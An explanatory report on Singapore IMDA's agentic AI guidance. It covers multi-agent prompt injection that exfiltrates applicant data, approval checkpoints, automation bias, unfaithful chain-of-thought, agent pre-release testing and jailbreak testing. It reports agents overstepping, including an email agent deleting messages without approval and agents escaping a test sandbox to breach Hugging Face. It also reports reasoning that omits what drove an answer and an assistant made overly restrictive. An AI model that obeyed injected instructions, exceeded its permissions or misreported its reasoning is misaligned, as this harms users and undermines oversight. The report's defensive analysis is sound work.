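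Protecting each agent in this way does not necessarily protect a group of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly handled it as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the hidden instruction in it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

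Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, uses two channels between agents, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model never reads. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL is small on average, but the Slack example shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it. The experiments used no policies on data, so they tested whether attackers could change the agents' actions, not whether they could corrupt the content.

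This result applies to IMDA's advice to use structured messages between agents. A message with separate fields for the recipient and the summary is still dangerous if the receiving model reads the summary as part of its instructions, so the deployer has to keep the summary field away from the planning model.

Separation has drawbacks. Multi-CaMeL made agents less useful, although the loss was modest for the strongest models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists other problems for companies, including delays, a growing number of policies to maintain, and side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak. The design also helps less when the right action depends on the untrusted text. The refund agent, for example, has to read a complaint to decide whether to pay. Its program might include the rule "if the bowl arrived broken, refund the price", with a quarantined model determining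 from the complaint whether it did. A customer who lies, or who tricks that model into answering yes, gets the refund through a step already in the program.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Not every deployer can rebuild an agent around two models. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guide to which combinations of abilities are dangerous. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

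- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs A, B and C should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web (A) and knows the customer's private details (B), so its designers restrict C by asking the customer to confirm every booking and payment. A research assistant that browses freely (A) and fills in forms (C) runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. A coding agent with access to live systems has B and C, so it may read only material from trusted authors.

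The refund agent has all three properties, because strangers write to it, it looks up orders, and it pays refunds and sends emails. The shop cannot remove any of them entirely without giving up the service, but it can narrow them. Restricting the email tool to the address on the order is not enough, even though Meta accepts trusted recipients as a restriction on C, because the attacker may be a customer with his own order. He could persuade the agent to look up someone else's order and send him the details.

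The order tool must therefore also limit access to the logged-in customer's orders, and it must take that customer's identity from the login, not from the agent. With these limits and the $100 cap, a successful injection could obtain an undeserved refund but could not reach another customer's data through those tools. A strict reading of Meta's rule would still require a person to approve each refund, but the shop might reasonably decide that a loss of up to $100 does not justify that approval.

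Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other safeguards. The rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the coding agent in Meta's example could still delete a live database without any attacker involved. A design that follows the rule can also fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Stability Solutions' public agent

Stability Solutions, a company in the United States and Singapore that builds blockchain systems for verifying data, applies different controls to internal and public agents. Its internal system, L3, has 26 agents that work around the clock on tasks such as writing code, fixing network problems and sending morning briefings. Stability gives L3 as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams, for example by warning engineers that an upgrade would clash with a marketing event.

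The company's first public agent, Howard, answers questions about L3 and the company through Slack and a web page. IMDA describes three extra controls. Howard has its own memory, containing only a dataset that L3's agents select for it. Stability's employees read outsiders' messages before Howard does and remove attacks and attempts to extract secrets. Howard also has explicit guardrails and "personality protocols" that discourage it from revealing confidential information.

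The separate memory is probably the most important of these, since Howard cannot reveal a trade secret that it never receives. But the agents that choose the dataset can access a great deal of confidential material, and they decide for themselves what is safe to share. If L3 includes a confidential product plan by mistake, Howard may repeat it in answer to an innocent question that employees would have no reason to block. A person could check the dataset before Howard receives it, which would take less work than reading every message. IMDA does not mention such a check and gives no figures for attacks or leaks.

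Stability expects to stop screening messages by hand as Howard becomes safer and more reliable. That would make Howard faster and cheaper to run, but its answers would then depend on what L3 had put in its memory and how well its model resisted manipulation in strangers' messages.

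## Human approval of agent actions

Stability's employees check what goes into an agent. Approval comes later, after the agent has chosen an action, and the agent waits at a checkpoint until a person consents. The four levels of human involvement differ mainly in the number of checkpoints.

IMDA considers continuous oversight impractical at scale, and the runaway billing agent is an example of why. It made 250 requests a minute, so at 30 seconds per check, reviewing every request would have taken 125 people working without a break. The deployer therefore has to choose which actions a person should review.

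### Where the agent has to wait

IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that could make the organisation liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Atypical behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
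- Limits set by the user, who might want to approve any purchase above a certain amount. These come on top of the organisation's own checkpoints.

If the list were applied literally, the invented kitchenware shop's refund agent would need approval in every case, because each case ends in an email and usually a payment. At one minute per approval, the 900 smaller requests would take an employee 15 hours a month, and nearly all of them would look alike. IMDA offers the list as examples, so the shop could keep its checkpoint for refunds above $100 and add one for atypical claims. Several complaints with nearly the same wording from new accounts would be a good trigger, since refunds of $100 or less would otherwise go through without approval.

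Software has to enforce the approval requirement, because an agent can lose an instruction to wait. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software appears to have dropped the instruction to wait when it condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An email tool that blocked deletions without a recorded approval would have prevented this.

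Limits that users set on an agent may protect them less than expected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another only on the ten that a model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

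The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, while those who decided on every action blocked 60% and those who had a model's help blocked 54%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. The size of the gap is uncertain because no real money or data was at stake and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other groups. But a user who wants protection from her own hasty approvals needs some rules set to "never" instead of "ask".

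### Requests and answers

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, to include useful extras such as a confidence score, and to leave out long logs and raw data. Many agents fall short of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. One example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though approving it authorises everything in the script.

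Even a plain description of an action may not be enough to judge it by, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed may lie outside the action. "Refund $180 for a cracked bowl" looks reasonable until the employee learns that the customer has claimed for three cracked bowls since June. The approval request should include that history. The payment tool should also tie the approval to the exact amount and card, because the agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

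A written explanation from the agent is less certain to help. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The shop's employee would probably learn more from the customer's photo than from the agent's written argument that the bowl is cracked.

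The type of response requested from the person should also fit the decision. IMDA considers a simple approval or rejection sufficient for decisions such as whether to grant access to a database. Letting the person edit an agent's plan before work starts may be more productive than asking them only to approve or reject it. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require a written justification before the person approves or rejects the action.

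Some evidence suggests that people review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Part of this gap probably exists because plans contain more to object to. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent could take harmful steps that the plan did not mention.

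A plain "no" to an agent can be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. Otherwise, if an employee refuses to let an agent upload a customer list to one website, the agent may try another.

Requiring approvers to justify their decisions in writing slows them down, but they can write "looks fine" every time. A stronger method is to have them decide before they see the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This saves less time, because approvers have to work through each case themselves.

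### When nobody can approve

Version 1.5 adds that software should deny an action by default when the approval system fails. IMDA's examples are when nobody can reach the approver and when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. If the refund agent proposes a $400 refund at two in the morning and the approver can't be reached, the payment tool rejects it and the customer has to wait. Automatically approving requests after an hour without a response would be more convenient, but fraudsters could then get refunds by requesting them at night.

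Denied or delayed approval can also cause harm. For example, an agent moving a delivery might cancel the old slot and then be unable to book the new one because the approver has gone home. The deployer can avoid this by requiring a single approval for both steps before the agent cancels the old slot, and by naming a deputy approver for urgent cases.

The rule for new actions works only if the software detects that an action is new. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories, so that a user's rule about deletion, for instance, would cover deletion tools from any supplier. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. If the program confidently puts a tool in the wrong category, it applies the wrong rule to that tool and never triggers the rule for new actions.

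### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue grows with the number of requests, so an approver who has already seen 60 harmless ones that day may not read the next. Automation bias can affect an approver who gets only one request a day. Sending fewer requests should therefore reduce fatigue but may not reduce the bias. IMDA adds that a humanlike design can also influence approvers.

The bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced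 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Language models raise the same problem in hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A deployer should probably expect better judgement from an employee who knows the subject and has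 to answer for the outcome, but the radiologists' results show that expertise doesn't guarantee it.

### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the evidence about agents specifically comes from software development, where they spread first. In a test Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

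The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They did know that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic published the result to support auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, so the company has an interest in showing that people do badly. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew their task was to find them. At work, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

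Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not always review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 64% of all developers surveyed. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative.

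Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. It reports that newer users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

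Interrupting an agent works for a developer who can undo a bad edit, but not for a payment that goes through in a second. Most interruptions don't seem to be prompted by danger. The most common reason in Anthropic's sample, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

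### Override rate and response time

IMDA wants deployers to audit whether oversight still works, and suggests two indicators in version 1.5. The override rate is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes, and a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. Response time is how long they take to respond, and a short time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

A low override rate can equally mean that the agent is good. If the reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, then

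override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

For 1,000 proposals this gives:

| Agent's error rate | Share caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 4 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 1 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but reviewers miss 16 errors in one row and only 1 in the other. Real reviewers also reject some correct proposals, which makes the rate even harder to interpret. If the careless reviewer in the second row rejected 1% of the correct proposals, the override rate would rise to about 1.4%, but the reviewer would catch no more errors. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't prove much by itself. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

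Response time has a similar weakness, because quick answers are appropriate for easy requests. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. Those who saw only the 10 actions a model had referred to them spent about 12 seconds on each but blocked slightly fewer of the unwanted actions. They were probably slower because a larger share of their requests were difficult.

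A more useful measure would compare the approval time with the length of the request. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word request takes nearly 40 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in three seconds has not read it. Managers should check this measure without setting a target, because a reviewer who knows the target can leave the window open while doing something else.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find people whose decisions deviate from the norm. This assumes that the norm is sound. If most of a team approves every request without reading it, the analysis will flag a person who reads the requests and rejects some.

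### Planting known errors

A deployer could check whether approvals reflect a good agent or a careless reviewer by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the reviewer rejects. This suggestion is analysis, not part of the framework's advice.

Suppose a large retailer has two reviewers who each override 0.4% of their agent's real proposals, and it plants 50 wrong proposals among those each one reviews. One reviewer catches 40 and the other catches 10, so their catch rates are about 80% and 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. Dividing the override rate by the catch rate gives an estimate of the agent's error rate, which is 0.5% for the first reviewer's agent and 2% for the second's. The second agent and its reviewer both need attention.

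Anthropic's experiment used much the same method, and it shows that approving a planted command must have no effect. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or the test will show only that people can spot absurd proposals. And they have to be rare, because reviewers who expect a trap in every third request will behave like the players of Wauters's game. The kitchenware shop would get results slowly, because with five planted errors among 100 large refunds a month, it would need ten months to reach 50 planted errors.

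### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An approver may want to read the agent's reasoning before deciding. IMDA warns that the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is not like human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent does.

It cites Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers gave models questions with a hint to the answer and, when a model used the hint, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) puts the range at 1–20%. It also describes later work by Young, who tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%.

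These percentages depend on the test. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows that results vary with the classifier used to judge faithfulness, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that they also vary with how a cue reaches the model. Researchers at the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. If the refund agent writes that it is paying because the customer threatened to sue, an employee learns something useful even if that was not the whole cause.

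An agent's reasoning is therefore better used to raise suspicion than to remove it. Claude Code's auto mode ignores that reasoning entirely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewing model did worse when the developers included the agent's messages and the results from its tools. Human approvers could similarly look at the action and the evidence before reading the agent's explanation.

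### Tencent's CodeBuddy

The Chinese technology company Tencent has built a coding agent, CodeBuddy, that can plan, write, test and deploy software. By default, the need for approval depends on the type of action:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Running shell commands | Approval, which becomes permanent for the project or command |
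| Network requests | Approval |
| Outside tools connected through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check the first time a new server connects |

Users and organisations can adjust these settings for each project. A prototype without live credentials may justify looser rules for routine edits, while a project with access to secrets or live systems needs stricter ones.

For complex commands, CodeBuddy adds an explanation in plain language. IMDA's example is a line of code that backs up a database. The user learns from the explanation that the agent will save a full compressed copy in a named folder and leave the original unchanged. This is much better than the bare command. But the explanation describes the operation as "read-only" and leaves out the risk of having a second copy of possibly sensitive data in another folder, so the user still has to think of that herself.

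Permanent approvals reduce fatigue but can cover more than the user intended. CodeBuddy therefore asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the user has already approved. For example, if a developer has permitted a command that fetches documentation from a website, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for a later version that fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. Salerno and colleagues would probably support this check, since they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

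The defaults leave a gap by letting an agent read files without approval. Reading a file of passwords does nothing irreversible, but the agent could then leak the passwords in a later network request. Stopping the leak depends on the approver noticing what that request contains. IMDA gives no figures for how many harmful commands the checkpoints have stopped.

### X0PA's recruitment checkpoints

X0PA sells recruitment software in which agents match, rank and interview candidates. Because hiring decisions matter so much to the people concerned, it keeps human checkpoints at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and they can override a recommendation. X0PA also trains them to recognise where the agents do badly, such as in assessing unusual career paths, candidates with little recorded history, or interviewees'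 communication styles.

The checkpoints are in sensible places, but the hiring experiment in *BiasLab* suggests that recruiters may follow a biased ranking most of the time. Showing them a score and a list of reasons could make this more likely. Also, a recruiter who looks only at the top 20 of 500 applicants can reject a weak candidate the agent favoured but will never see a strong one it placed 300th. X0PA's customers could have recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the scores.

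User feedback can help X0PA refine the system when recruiters correct mistakes. But if recruiters mostly agree with the rankings out of habit, the system may treat their agreement as confirmation that the rankings are right. IMDA does not report how often recruiters override the rankings, or any hiring outcomes.

### Fewer checkpoints, with limits behind them

The case for fewer checkpoints is that reviewers' attention is limited and most actions do not need it. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would produce eight requests per 1,000 actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and finds that sending them more actions can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a simulation, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% among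 Anthropic's testers.

The same 17% refusal rate is the best reason not to rely on checkpoints, because the testers had not yet had time to get tired. Choosing the right actions to refer for approval is not enough either. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

Adding a human to an automated reviewer may achieve little if the human has to review every command. In Anthropic's test, people refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might contribute more. Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but notes that 11% of the harmful commands would still get through, and wants more independent evidence on prompt injection.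 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The kitchenware shop has to choose how to handle the 100 refund requests above $100 that it receives each month. An employee now spends five minutes on each. If the agent investigated each request and she spent one minute deciding whether to approve its proposal, she would save less than seven hours a month. At the 92% success rate assumed earlier, about eight proposals would be wrong. If every mistake were an undeserved refund of $2,000 and she caught 80% of them, the shop would lose about $3,200 a month. If she caught 20%, it would lose about $12,800.

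Seven hours of work is not worth that risk until the shop knows her catch rate. If it goes ahead anyway, it should use software to limit the refunds she can approve each day, as it does for those the agent pays on its own. Three or four large requests arrive on an ordinary day, so a $6,000 limit would seldom delay an honest customer.

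## Testing agents before release

The invented kitchenware shop has so far only assumed that its refund agent handles 92% of requests correctly. Testing the agent before release would measure the actual rate. IMDA recommends such tests to check that an agent works as expected and that its controls are effective. IMDA lists no new testing advice among the main changes in version 1.5, but the revised text adds accounts of two real tests.

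### What to test

An agent that behaves safely in conversation may not do so when it uses tools. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a joint exercise by several countries' institutes in which agents behaved safely in about 40% of English-language tests. In an earlier exercise on conversational tasks, the best pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so tool use may explain only part of the gap.

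IMDA suggests four things to test in addition to the usual checks on a model's output. The shop could turn each into test cases:

| What to test | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | Does the agent complete the task accurately? | One bowl in a set of four arrives broken, and the policy allows a quarter of the price |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow its procedure and ask for approval when required? | A customer claims $180, which an employee has to approve |
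| Tool calls | Does it use the right tools, permissions and inputs, in the right order? | The customer has two recent orders, and only one arrived damaged |
| Robustness | How does it handle errors and unusual cases? | The payment company's system pays the refund but returns an error message |

An agent that retries a payment may pay the customer twice. Its email to her would look the same whether it paid once or twice, so a test that checked only the email would miss the mistake. IMDA therefore wants deployers to examine the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

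The framework also suggests using different graders for different parts of an agent's work. Ordinary software can confirm that the agent made one payment for the right amount, while a person or a second model judges whether its email is polite. Somebody should still review each run as a whole, because an agent that opens three strangers' orders before finding the right one may pass every check on single steps.

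Limits enforced by software need far fewer tests than the model does because they treat the same input the same way every time. A programmer can check the shop's $100 refund cap with a refund of exactly $100, one of $100.01, and a few small refunds on the same order that add up to more than $100.

IMDA recommends testing agents that work together both individually and as a group, and checking what happens to the others if an attacker takes over one. The fictional manufacturer could have given its procurement agent a forecast of 105K units, ten times the usual number, to see whether the agent would question it.

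The test environment should resemble the live one as closely as possible, but a realistic environment can let an agent do real damage. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached the software repository Hugging Face. The shop can connect its agent to a copy of the order database and a dummy payment service, so that a mistaken refund costs nothing.

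### How many runs are enough

An agent can handle a request well one time and badly the next, because the language model behind it usually generates text partly at random. IMDA advises deployers to test at scale on varied data, and to repeat the same cases, sometimes with small changes, to check that the results are stable. IMDA doesn't say how many runs are enough, but a short calculation gives a minimum.

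Suppose the agent has the same probability p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

An agent that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a clean record over 300 runs puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the rule of thumb used earlier, n ≈ 3/p for small p.

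| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate would allow in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. But a large retailer that pays 10,000 refunds a month cannot rule out ten failures a month after 3,000 test runs without a failure.

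A clean record is also hard to achieve. An agent that fails an average of once in 2,000 runs has half the target failure rate of one in 1,000, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same 0.1% bound. If the developers fix the fault, they have changed the agent and should restart the count with fresh cases, because the agent will do well on the cases used to fix it.

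The number of runs should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If the shop's agent wrongly paid 1% of the 900 requests it handles each month, the shop would lose at most $900, so 300 runs might be enough for refunds. The shop would probably want a much lower rate for emails that disclose a customer's address, and confirming a lower rate takes more runs. An employee who spent five minutes on each run would need 250 hours to check 3,000 by hand.

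### Why live results can be worse

Repeating a few test cases many times does not produce independent evidence. Suppose an agent always fails on one type of request that makes up 5% of the total. If testers pick ten requests at random and run each 30 times, they have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing that type in all 300 runs. If they instead picked 300 requests at random and ran each once, they would almost certainly find the fault.

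The mix of requests can also change after release. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and on 5% of requests about gifts, where the person writing didn't place the order. If gift requests make up 1% of the test cases, the failure rate in testing will be about 0.15%. If they make up 30% of live requests after Christmas, the failure rate will be about 1.6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

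Random tests can miss failures that fraudsters look for on purpose. If one message in 1,000 would trick a shop's agent, a random sample will rarely contain it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it every day. The shop should therefore run deliberate attacks, such as prompt injection, as well as random tests. The success rate of those attacks is a poor measure of how often the agent fails with honest customers, so the shop should report the two figures separately.

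### The Starter Kit of October 2026

IMDA launched a guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, on 14 October 2026. Chee reports that more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Its tests check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made before reaching a result. They also check whether the agent took erroneous or unauthorised actions, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

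AsiaOne lists the kit's four steps. The refund agent shows what each might involve:

1. Identify risks. The shop lists undeserved refunds, wrongly refused refunds and emails that disclose another customer's details.
2. Design tests. For the third risk, a test customer asks about "my sister's order" and gives her sister's name but not the order number.
3. Analyse results and logs. The agent's reply reveals nothing, but the log shows that it opened the sister's order. The shop counts this as a failure of the order tool's access limit, which should have blocked the request.
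4. Monitor and retest. The shop keeps the case and runs it again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

The new kit extends IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five risks in applications such as chatbots. The earlier kit also gives guidance on what scores are good enough and how much testing different settings require. Deployers should match the extent of testing to the risks, according to *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. For the shop, that would mean spending more time testing emails and payments than the tone of its replies.

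### Knovel's test of City Developments' system

The October kit draws partly on the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme that grew out of a pilot that IMDA and its subsidiary AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. One participant was City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company whose managers use an internal assistant to ask about sales, leases and hotel revenue. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes each question to a specialist agent for the relevant area of the business. CDL mainly worried that managers might obtain figures from areas they had no right to see.

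IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested, before release, whether an AI assistant would reveal data to users who were not authorised to see it. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of data, giving 28 combinations. Its testers logged in to restricted accounts and worked towards forbidden topics over several messages. For example, someone with access only to property data would ask indirectly about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that an authorised account received. They also gave the assistant partly correct details of its own instructions and tools to see whether it would correct the errors.

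The assistant generally resisted direct requests. In a new session, it also refused an indirect question about restricted data. But when the testers asked the same indirect question after several legitimate ones, it complied. Testing long conversations and indirect wording separately would therefore have missed the fault.

CDL's rule was that a user's role and entitlements determine access. The weak point was probably the step before the rule was applied, when a model had to work out what a question was about. A database that checks the logged-in user's permissions on every query would not depend on the model's judgement.

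Knovel also found inconsistent answers. When asked the same question in two different wordings, the assistant gave the average time left on a property's leases as 0.02 years and 0.0177 years. It sometimes answered "unknown" when the database contained the figure.

After CDL made changes, Knovel repeated its tests and found that the access fault was gone and the numbers were consistent. But the assistant now refused to explain how it had reached an answer, although it had explained this properly before. The changes had made it too restrictive, and CDL learned this only because Knovel also retested functions that had worked the first time.

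The published results show that the fault existed and that a specific fix corrected it, but they don't include a failure rate, so readers can't tell how often other wordings might still trigger it. The work took about 290 hours, 50 from CDL and 240 from Knovel, for roughly 1,000 interactions. The kitchenware shop's agent saves 75 hours a month, so the shop would need almost four months to recover that time and would have to settle for a smaller test.

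### Accredited testers

A company without testing expertise may find it hard to tell a good outside tester from a bad one. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026 to help with this. The AI Verify Foundation assesses testing firms' technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. The programme's first five firms, named on 14 October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

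Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only specific competencies, and Ng Cher Pong said at the launch that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, gives the older Starter Kit for language model applications as an example of the standard used to judge a firm's methods. A deployer should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers tool calls and whole workflows.

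Accreditation applies to the tester and does not certify that the tested systems are safe. The foundation adds that an assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. If the shop hired an accredited firm in November and switched to a new model in December, it would need at least some of the tests repeated. The shop would also still be responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

### The trial by Google and Singapore agencies

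Agents can do some of this testing themselves. Google's 2025 computer-use trial with CSA, GovTech and IMDA included using an agent to check government websites. CSA reports that the agent measured response times, tried the search functions and identified faults that the testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text.

The second use was testing chatbots for safety. The agent typed in prompts based on real jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and recorded the replies. It entered the prompts with close to full accuracy, even in different languages and formats, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. But it worked from screenshots and had difficulty copying longer replies accurately. This is a serious weakness in a safety tester, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice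 in its last paragraph will pass the test if the copy omits that paragraph. An agent that read the page's underlying text would avoid the problem on many sites.

Early in the trial, the model's own content filters also blocked some of the harmful prompts it was supposed to enter. A deployer that loosens such filters for testing has to restore them for the live service.

In the third use, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. The testers gave it personal details that the application didn't need, and IMDA says the agent included some of these details in a significant number of cases. Its reasoning logs suggest that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to enter everything it had received. A clearer instruction might correct that assumption, but giving the agent only what the form asks for is more reliable.

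The testers designed attacks to suit each use. An agent that tests chatbots has to read their replies, so the testers built a hostile chatbot, which sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. For the other two uses, they considered instructions hidden in web content such as advertisements. The social assistance agent occasionally went to other websites after mistaking text on a page for an instruction.

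IMDA and CSA describe in words how often these failures occur, but give no counts. Their accounts are useful for choosing test cases, but a deployer cannot use them to estimate a failure rate, and newer agents may do better.

### Models as graders

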